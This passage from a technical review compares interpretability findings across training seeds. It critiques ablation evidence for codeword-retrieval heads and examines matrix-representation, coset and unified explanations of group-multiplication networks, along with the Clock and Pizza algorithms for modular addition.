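By the end of training, the selected heads hardly mattered in seeds 123 and 314. Removing all 48 heads in the last three layers still lowered accuracy to 0.14 in seed 123 and 0.29 in seed 314. The late layers were therefore still essential, but other heads in them could now retrieve the codeword. Except in seed 42, the table of selected heads thus describes an earlier stage of training better than it does the finished model.

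The best evidence that the runs differ comes from removing whole layers, because the result doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered or selected. At step 4,000, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 left seed 42 at 0.83 but lowered seed 149 from 0.83 to 0.15. This difference in position is much bigger than the one Trott found for previous-token heads in Pythia, which was between layers 3 and 4. Bali and colleagues found the least stable heads in the middle layers, but the contrast here is between the first layer and the last few.

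### Removing one run's heads from another run

Xu also took the heads selected in one run and removed the heads with the same layer and head numbers from the other runs. In a figure caption, Xu writes that this has no effect. That is true of seed 42, where removing the late heads selected in seed 271 left accuracy at 0.838. But it is wrong for seed 271. There, removing the first-layer heads selected in seed 42 lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, slightly more than removing the run's own set did. The results for the other runs are mixed:

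| Run | Step | Accuracy | Without heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 271 | 2,000 | 0.526 | 0.251 |
| Seed 149 | 4,000 | 0.832 | 0.668 |
| Seed 256 | 4,000 | 0.827 | 0.829 |
| Seed 256 | 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.605 |
| Seed 314 | 10,000 | 0.889 | 0.666 |
| Seed 123 | 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

These results can't show that the four first-layer heads are part of the retrieval circuit in five of the six runs, although Xu interprets them that way elsewhere. Head numbers are arbitrary across independent runs, so removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 from seed 271 amounts to removing four first-layer heads at random.

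If each run had its own four important heads among the 16 in the first layer, a random set of four would include at least one of them 73% of the time. Finding an effect in four of the five other runs is therefore about what we would expect by chance, even if the heads did not correspond across runs.

It is also possible that removing almost any four first-layer heads would damage seed 271, because every later layer uses their output. Xu's control for this run doesn't rule that out, because it removed random heads only from layers 6 and 7. That makes it a fair comparison for the run's own late heads, but not for first-layer heads.

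The right control is to remove other sets of four first-layer heads from seed 271 at the same checkpoint, and to measure the loss on ordinary text as well. If most sets lower retrieval to about 0.25, heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 aren't special. If only a few sets do, and the loss hardly changes, seed 271 has specific retrieval heads in its first layer, and these four heads include some of them. There are only 1,820 possible sets, and the model is small enough that one could test them all.

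A single random set of heads wouldn't be enough as a control. When Xu removed random heads from Pythia-1B, a larger model, one set raised accuracy on a copying test from 4% to 36%. With eight other sets, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from below 1% to 28%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a follow-up study of three models with about a billion parameters, used ten random control sets for each test.

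The same problem affects Xu's comparison of the late heads. The sets selected in seeds 149 and 256 share two head numbers, (6,2) and (7,13). Removing the seed 149 set from seed 256 lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.65, while sets with no numbers in common had little or no effect. Xu sees this as evidence that the runs share heads. But removing two of the heads that seed 256 relies on should lower its accuracy, whatever the heads with those numbers do in seed 149.

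Xu also notes that head (7,13) appears in three runs' sets of heads, and suggests that training may favour it. But even if each run's late heads were drawn at random from the same layers, the chance of some head number appearing in at least three runs would be more than one in three.

Matching the heads by what they do would be more informative. One could find the first-layer heads that attend most to the codeword in each run, remove them, and compare the effect with that of removing other first-layer heads. This would show whether the role recurs across runs, even if the heads' numbers differ.

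### Did the runs differ only in their seed?

Xu describes the six runs as identical apart from the seed, which sets the starting weights. It is unclear whether the seed also changes the order of the stories and codewords, so differences between the runs may come from the starting weights, the data order, or both.

The published settings are consistent with this description but incomplete. Xu lists the same settings for seeds 42 and 271, including a doubling of the weight on the codeword task at step 4,000. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) gives the same learning rate, weight decay and number of steps for seeds 42, 123, 149 and 256, but omits $\beta_2$, the AdamW setting that controls how quickly past gradient sizes lose influence over the scaling of each update. Neither paper covers seed 314.

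Nothing suggests that $\beta_2$ differed between the six runs. A difference would have mattered, because Xu found in a separate experiment that lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.80 reduced the best accuracy on harder inputs from 0.94 to 0.68.

The figures for seed 42 are harder to explain. Xu gives its accuracy at step 800 as about 0.5 in one place and 0.98 in another. On the harder test, the seed 42 run scored 0.94 at that step, but Xu reports a peak of only 0.78 for a seed 42 run with the settings above. These numbers may come from different runs or different test sets. Seed 42 is the only run that seems to retrieve the codeword without late heads, so if it was also trained differently, the seed might not be the reason for its unusual circuit.

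To look for a cause in the starting weights, Xu checked whether the selected heads began training with stronger query and key matrices. They did in five of eight comparisons, each covering one layer in one run, but their matrices were weaker in two. Eight comparisons are too few to show whether stronger matrices give a head an early advantage.

### Circuit layout and harder inputs

Seed 271 scored 0.66 on the harder test and seed 42 scored 0.33. Xu suggests that seed 271 generalises better because its circuit is spread over the first and late layers. Two runs can't establish this, because they also differ in many other ways. Even if the circuit's layout had no effect, the run with the broader circuit would score higher half the time.

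Which of the two runs scores higher also depends on when in training they are tested. On harder inputs, Xu found that accuracy swung between 0.40 and 0.78 in seed 42 and between 0.20 and 0.67 in seed 271, so seed 42 reached the higher peak. Late in training, accuracy fell below 0.20 in both runs.

Seed 42 provides the best evidence against a simple link between circuit layout and generalisation. Its score on the harder test fell from 0.94 at step 800 to 0.22 at step 4,000, although at both steps the model relied on the same four first-layer heads and removing every head in the last two layers hardly affected its accuracy on the main test. Removing the four control heads at step 4,000 raised the score on the harder test to 0.34, so heads outside the circuit affect it too.

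The other four runs add little support. Xu sorts the six runs into those that use the first layer only (seed 42, with 0.33), late layers only (seed 123, with 0.50) or both (the other four, with 0.66 to 0.95). If layout made no difference, the four runs that use both would take the top four places one time in 15. But this grouping depends on whether heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 matter in each run, which is largely due to how the heads are numbered. Removing the whole first layer lowers accuracy in seed 123 from 0.998 to 0.21, so this run might belong with the other four. The removal also raises the loss on ordinary text from 1.44 to 3.70, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage is specific to retrieval.

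Xu treats the link as a hypothesis and estimates that testing it would take 8 to 12 runs. Such a test would need to compare the runs at several fixed steps and define each circuit's layout without relying on head numbers.

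## Group multiplication networks: one family of solutions, different choices in each run

Xu's six runs are hard to compare because nobody can list all the ways a transformer might retrieve a codeword. Chughtai and colleagues studied toy networks that multiply the elements of a finite group. Mathematicians can list the possible solutions to this task, which makes the networks easier to compare.

### Groups, and matrices that stand for their elements

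A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the same set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it's combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. When three elements are combined in a given order, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

The rotations that leave a regular polygon looking the same form a group. A polygon with 113 corners has 113 of these rotations, numbered 0 to 112 by how many steps they turn it. Rotation 100 followed by rotation 20 gives rotation 7, because 113 steps make a full turn. Combining these rotations is the same as adding their numbers modulo 113.

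The 120 ways to reorder five items form another group, called $S_5$. The result of combining two reorderings can depend on which comes first. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

A representation assigns a square matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For rotation number $x$ of the polygon with 113 corners, one can use the matrix

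$$\rho_k(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi k x}{113} & -\sin\frac{2\pi k x}{113} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi k x}{113} & \cos\frac{2\pi k x}{113} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The number $k$ is the frequency. With $k = 1$, each step turns the plane by 1/113 of a circle, and with $k = 16$, by 16/113. Frequencies 1 to 56 give different representations, and frequencies 57 to 112 repeat them with the direction of rotation reversed.

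For $S_5$, the simplest useful representation is the sign, a single number that is 1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, which come from the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder a list of five numbers. Reordering never changes the sum of the numbers, so one dimension carries no information and can be dropped.

Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has five other irreducible representations: a trivial one that assigns 1 to every element, the standard one multiplied by the sign, two with five dimensions, and one with six. Any solution built from representations must use some of these seven.

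### The algorithm in three steps

Chughtai and colleagues' main network has no attention heads. Each of the two inputs has its own embedding, a learned list of numbers for each group element. The embeddings feed a layer of 128 neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an output layer then scores each possible answer. Chughtai and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with four heads, but earlier work on modular addition had found that attention didn't matter in that design. The comparison between seeds is therefore about what the neurons compute.

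Each network trained on a random-looking fraction of the multiplication table (40% in the main experiment) and had to fill in the rest. The networks first memorised their examples and only much later learned to answer new ones, a delay known as grokking. Chughtai and colleagues propose that they end up with the following algorithm:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
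2. The neurons multiply them, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. The output layer scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of a representation matrix is called its character. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ is the identity when $c = ab$. The right answer therefore gets the highest score, though other answers can tie with it if the representation maps several elements to the same matrix.

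Addition modulo 6 with frequency 1 is a small example. Each step is a rotation by 60°. To add 2 and 5, the network multiplies a rotation by 120° and one by 300°:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is a rotation by 60°. Undoing the rotation for each candidate $c$ leaves an angle of $60° \times (7 - c)$, and the trace is twice its cosine:

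| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The highest score goes to 1, which is 7 modulo 6.

Modulo 113, a single frequency would also work, but by a small margin, with the right answer scoring 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 1.997. Combining several frequencies widens the gap, because different wrong answers score close to the right one at each frequency. At frequency 16, an answer that is off by 7 scores 1.997, but at frequency 56 it scores −1.96.

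### What changed between seeds

Chughtai and colleagues trained four seeds of each architecture on addition modulo 113, and listed the frequencies that contributed to each network's scores:

| Seed | Transformer: frequencies | Network without attention: number of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 13 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 11 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 15 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 10 |

The transformers share hardly any frequencies. Only frequency 56 appears in two runs. If each run had drawn its frequencies at random, we would expect about 1.3 matches between pairs of runs.

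Much of this apparent difference between runs comes from how we label the numbers. If we multiply every number by 2, modulo 113, every correct sum remains correct, but a network that used frequency 16 now uses frequency 8. Since 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any frequency into any other. The starting weights are also drawn from the same distribution for every number, so every frequency is equally likely, as long as the training examples are chosen at random. The choice of frequency 16 over 43 is therefore about as informative as the index of an attention head.

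Relabelling can't change how many frequencies a network uses, so the difference between three and four is real. The longer lists for the networks without attention are harder to interpret. In seed 2, the frequencies are 7, 22, 25, 24, 36, 30, 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are the doubles of five others (the double of 36 is 72, whose representation is the mirror image of the one for 41). In one of the runs on addition modulo 118, the list contains six frequencies and their doubles.

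These doubles are probably by-products of ReLU, which distorts a wave and so adds a weaker one at twice the frequency. Chughtai and colleagues counted any representation whose correlation with the scores was above 0.005, so they probably counted these weaker waves too. Seed 2's eleven representations may therefore reflect only about six independent choices. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that transformers learned fewer representations than the smaller networks without attention, and the doubles seem to explain part of that gap.

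$S_5$ provides better evidence, because relabelling can't turn one of its irreducible representations into another. Here are the representations that four seeds of each architecture learned, in the order in which they learned them:

| Seed | Network without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign, standard × sign, standard, one 5-dimensional | Sign, standard × sign |
| 2 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard × sign |
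| 3 | Sign, standard, the other 5-dimensional | Sign, standard |
| 4 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard |

Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 seeds of the network without attention on $S_5$. Runs most often learned two representations, typically the sign and standard ones, but some learned more. The standard × sign representation and the two five-dimensional ones each appeared less often, at about the same rate. No run learned the six-dimensional one, though at the 95% confidence level it could still appear in up to 6% of runs.

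The runs differed least on the sign representation, which they consistently learned first. In the run that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the network learned the sign representation around step 250 and the standard representation around step 50,000. The sign is easy to learn but can't solve the task alone, since it only narrows 120 possible answers to 60.

Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simpler representations, meaning those with fewer dimensions, but found only a loose tendency. Some runs learned five-dimensional representations although four dimensions are enough. The standard representation was also much more common than standard × sign, which has the same number of dimensions and, by their account, performs better for a given total size of the weights.

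They take these results as evidence for weak universality, since every run seems to draw on the same family of solutions, and against strong universality, since the runs differ in which representations they learn, how many and in what order. The $S_5$ results support this interpretation better than the frequencies do, but the interpretation depends on the claim that all the runs use the proposed algorithm.

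### What the variance figures measure

Much of the evidence for that claim comes from a table of "fraction of variance explained", the share of the variation in each part of a network that the predicted representations account for. In the $S_5$ networks without attention, this share averages above 99.9% for the embeddings and 94% for the output layer. It averages 89% for the neurons, but only 12% for the product $\rho(ab)$ alone, the part that the algorithm needs.

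The 12% looks alarming, but even a perfectly understood neuron would have a low figure. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the signs of the two inputs, each 1 or −1. A typical sign neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_a + s_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + s_a + s_b + s_a s_b\right).$$

Leaving out the constant, the neuron's variation comes equally from $s_a$, $s_b$ and their product, so the product explains only a third of it. The network can still recover the product by combining four neurons:

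$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_a + s_b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s_a - s_b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s_a - s_b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s_a + s_b) = 2 s_a s_b$$

Chughtai and colleagues found neurons of all four kinds in their main run. Removing the $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ parts from the neurons didn't change the loss, but removing the $\rho(ab)$ part for the standard representation raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

The figures for the final scores vary more. Characters explain 93% to 98% of the variation in the modulo 113 runs, but only 39% to 85% in the $S_5$ runs without attention, and as little as 25% in one transformer trained on another group. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to the neurons, which can only approximate matrix multiplication and produce by-products that end up in the scores. In their main run, discarding everything except the two predicted characters lowered the loss by 70%,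 so the discarded part was not useful.

This defence doesn't work for every run. Chughtai and colleagues also measured the loss after keeping only the $\rho(ab)$ parts of the neurons. The loss usually fell in the $S_5$ networks, as they predicted, but in one transformer trained on addition modulo 118 it rose from 0.0000002 to 1.01, so that network must also use something else.

The high figures for the embeddings show only that each neuron's inputs are mixtures of the entries of the right matrices. A network could use such mixtures without multiplying two matrices.

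### Cosets: a different explanation of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the reorderings of six items. They concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full group, and cosets, which are the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the full group. For example, the reorderings that leave item 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that move item 1 to position 3 form one of its cosets.

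On this account, a neuron tests a simple fact about the answer, such as whether item 1 ends up in position 5. This happens if the first reordering moves item 1 to some position and the second moves whatever is in that position to position 5. The neuron turns each half into a number:

| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first reordering moves item 1 there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
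| If the second moves that position's item to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the positions match. If the first reordering moves item 1 to position 2 (which gives 2) and the second moves the item in position 4 to position 5 (also 2), the sum is 4, so the neuron fires, which means item 1 can't be in position 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. The 25 combinations of item and position together identify every reordering of five items.

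To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's input $f$ still varies within the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}\left[f|_{gH}\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The sum runs over the cosets $gH$, and a value near zero means $f$ is almost constant within each coset. One neuron's value fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000. Across all finished networks, more than 99.2% of neurons had a value below 1 for some subgroup, and most were below a millionth. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and reduced it to 98% or 99% in the other two.

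Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which doesn't set negative sums to zero. Without retraining, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. This makes sense if the neurons test whether a sum is zero, and the researchers argue that it wouldn't be expected if the network used the matrix algorithm.

The scores could match the characters this well even if the networks don't multiply matrices. For the standard representation, the trace of a reordering's matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. The score in step 3 is therefore the number of items the candidate puts in the right position, minus one. A network that checks positions one by one can produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so we can't tell from the scores which method a network uses.

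The choice of explanation also affects which runs count as the same. Stander and colleagues found circuits based on a subgroup of ten elements, the symmetries of a pentagon. Each circuit involved one of the two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. Classifying the circuits by representation would separate them into two kinds, but Stander and colleagues argue that both behave identically.

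### A unified account, checked with proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both explanations described real properties of the neurons but left out how the neurons work together. In their account, each circuit uses a representation $\rho$ and a finite set of vectors that the matrices of $\rho$ rearrange among themselves. The standard representation of $S_5$ has five such vectors, one for each item, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network that multiplies reorderings of four items.

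There is a neuron for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from this set. For inputs $x$ and $y$, it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(b^\top \rho(x)\, a - a^\top \rho(y)\, b'\right),$$

and it contributes to the score of answer $z$ with the weight $-b^\top \rho(z)\, b'$. The vector $a$ is the same for every pair.

In the example with five items, $a$ is the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, while $b$ and $b'$ select the position and the item to test. A neuron that fires mainly lowers the scores of answers that put its item in its position. Only the right answer never has its score lowered this way, because the neurons for its five placements all receive zero as input. Chughtai and colleagues observed that the inputs are mixtures of matrix entries, and Stander and colleagues observed that they are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties must have this form.

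This also explains why the networks tend to learn the standard representation. Its smallest set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for standard × sign has ten, so a circuit needs 100, which is most of the 128 neurons that Chughtai and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues report that the smaller a representation's smallest set, the more often networks learned it across the 50 seeds. So the networks do seem to learn simpler solutions more often, but simplicity depends on the number of neurons required, not the number of dimensions.

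To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

1. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculated by how much its score for the right answer exceeds every other score. The idealised network treats all input pairs alike, so checking one pair is enough.
3. They calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
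4. They counted the input pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. On those pairs, the real network must be right.

Testing all 14,400 pairs directly took 2.2 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The proof took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

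A proof can fail because its estimates are too cautious, so these failures don't show that the explanations are wrong. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, 45 of them clearly didn't match the explanation. In some, different neurons used different versions of the vector $a$. These networks also had larger weights and a higher loss, so their training may have stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

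Two explanations of $S_5$ networks turned out to be partial descriptions of one mechanism, so the disagreement between them is not evidence that different seeds learn different algorithms. The networks that don't fit the unified account could still be evidence of that. All 100 networks use single representations and cosets, so I expect most of the exceptions to be incomplete versions of the same circuit, but nobody has shown how they reach the right answer.

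### What decides which representations a run learns

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), a study of modular addition, helps explain why different runs learn different frequencies. It found that a frequency is more likely to survive training if the random starting weights contain more of it, or if it starts with a larger gradient, which makes training strengthen it faster.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for any finite group. The proof applies to a simplified network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU, trains on the whole multiplication table and starts with very small outputs. With probability one, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). For groups in which order doesn't matter, such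 as addition modulo 113, every representation except the trivial one is equally likely, and a neuron almost always ends up with the one that starts ahead.

In a wide enough network, this would remove most of the difference between seeds. When He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on a group with only 15 elements, all the frequencies appeared in nearly equal numbers. Two such networks would have the same frequencies and differ mainly in which neurons represent them. But width can't be the only factor, because Chughtai and colleagues' transformers had 512 neurons but used fewer frequencies than the networks with 128. Weight decay, which the simplified network lacks, may matter too, since it favours solutions with smaller weights.

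For groups in which order matters, more neurons in the simplified networks settle on representations with many dimensions, because these make up more of the random starting weights. The $S_5$ networks behave differently. The six-dimensional representation accounts for 30% of their starting weights on average and the sign for less than 1%, yet all 50 of the seeds that Chughtai and colleagues trained failed to learn the six-dimensional representation, while the sign consistently came first. A large share of the starting weights is evidently not enough when neurons are scarce and a circuit needs many of them.

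The order of learning may depend on the data as well as the seed. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with extremely small starting weights learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each one is present in the input encoding. In modular addition with a separate input for each number, all frequencies are equally strong, so the order depends on chance. A different encoding could make the order more consistent between runs.

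No one can yet calculate how likely a given run is to learn a given set of representations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and asks how the probabilities depend on the number of neurons and the strength of weight decay. For most groups, Chughtai and colleagues' published tables include only four runs per architecture, which is too few to test a proposed answer. However, retraining networks this small hundreds of times takes little compute.

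## Modular addition: whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms

Modular addition is the simplest of the group-multiplication tasks, but researchers still disagree about how many methods networks use for it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small transformers can use two different methods, the Clock and the Pizza. Two papers from 2025, by largely the same group of researchers, argue that these are the same method.

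The disagreement affects how we compare runs. Runs with different seeds learn different frequencies, but that difference is mostly a matter of labelling. If the seed can also change how a network uses its circular embeddings, then runs can learn different solutions even to a task this simple.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Both methods start with numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Modulo 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. In general, the number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is the frequency. A trained network usually has several circles, each with its own frequency, called a key frequency.

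The Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. The sum of 300° and 90° is 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. So 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it needs these formulas to find the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

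This is the same calculation as multiplying two rotation matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' proposed algorithm, so the network has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its values by attention weights that also depend on the input.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 has the coordinates (0.25, 0.07), which puts it at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. This marks the same answer, because all pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on one line through the centre:

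| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 2 + 11 | 60° and 330° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 + 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |

Each of the 12 answers has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer's position, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. For example, twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position as 30°.

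Averaging needs no multiplication, and a network can double the angle with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The doubling relies on the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. For the midpoint of 10 and 3, |0.25| − |0.07| = 0.18 gives a rough horizontal coordinate, and a similar calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.09 for the vertical one. The resulting point is at about 27°, closer to 1 (at 30°) than to any other number. Real networks are more precise. In one that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons carried out this step together for a single circle.

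In both methods, the network then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. For one circle, the scores are

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example, the right answer scores 1 with the Clock but 0.26 with the Pizza.

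A network that only adds two points on a circle can't avoid a factor like this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed such networks, and their explanation is easiest to follow for neurons that square their inputs. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two numbers, a neuron with phase $\phi$ computes

$$\bigl(\cos(x+\phi)+\cos(y+\phi)\bigr)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\frac{x-y}{2}\,\bigl(1+\cos(x+y+2\phi)\bigr).$$

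The sum of the angles appears on the right, shifted by twice the phase. In trained ReLU networks, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights did have twice the phase of its input weights, and that the phases of neurons with the same frequency were evenly spread. With squaring neurons, summing over evenly spread phases cancels the unwanted 1 and leaves the Pizza formula with its factor squared.

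### Why the Pizza needs several circles

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The points for 1 and 7 are at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so no later step can distinguish the two pairs, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two points on a circle are exactly opposite. But some pairs are nearly opposite, and their scores are so small that slight errors can change the answer. Additional circles solve this because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The main example of a Pizza network had three circles, with key frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the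 third.

To test this, the researchers removed all but one circle from the network's embeddings. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. Their example of a Clock network reached 100% with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

The Pizza network also had three helper circles, which place the numbers at twice the angle. Modulo 12, both 1 and 7 are at 60° on such a circle, and their sum, 8, is at 240° on the original circle, directly opposite 60°. The network can therefore use the helper circles to find the answer for the pairs that the original circle can't handle. All six circles together gave 100% accuracy, but the helpers contributed little to the finished network, and alone they got only 16.7% of the sums right. Zhong and colleagues suspect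 that the helpers form early to compensate for the weakness of the main circles, and that weight decay later makes them less important.

### Two measures for telling the methods apart

The two example networks are one-layer, four-head transformers that differ only in their attention. The Clock network has normal attention, while the Pizza network has constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are and so can't multiply them.

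Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures that could classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings, sim is cosine similarity, and $S$ is a random set of 100 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the same change to either one has the same effect, and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the measure is lower.

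The second measure, distance irrelevance, shows how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference. If $L_{ij}$ is the score of the right answer for inputs $i$ and $j$, then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{ij})}.$$

The numerator of $q$ is the standard deviation of the score among pairs with the same difference $d$, averaged over $d$. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score among all pairs. In a perfect Pizza, the score depends only on the difference, so $q$ is 0. Typical values are 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

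| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Normal attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Both measures have weaknesses. A network with constant attention would score close to 100% on gradient symmetricity even if it used some unknown third method, because it uses only the sum of the two embeddings, apart from one connection that bypasses the attention layer. Distance irrelevance is undefined for a perfect Clock, which gives the right answer the same score for every pair, so both standard deviations are zero. The value of 0.85 therefore comes from the network's departures from the Clock formula.

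Comparing the two formulas with the network's scores gives better evidence for the Pizza. With only one circle left in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variation in all the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas differ by a single factor and their scores are strongly correlated, so the 75% is not evidence that the network partly uses the Clock.

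### What the settings decide and what the seed decides

A comparison of two architectures can't show whether the seed matters. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained networks in between, by mixing normal and constant attention:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

$M$ is a head's normal attention pattern, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. The experiments used one-layer transformers trained with random attention rates between 0 and 1, first with a vector width of 128 and then with random vector widths between 32 and 512.

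Among networks with circular embeddings, the Clock was dominant at high attention rates and the Pizza at low ones. The boundary between them was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate for the Clock to dominate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this effect of width to wider networks having more powerful linear layers, while a head can still multiply each token's vector by only one number. The results were similar when they used a smoother activation function than ReLU, gave the two numbers being added separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

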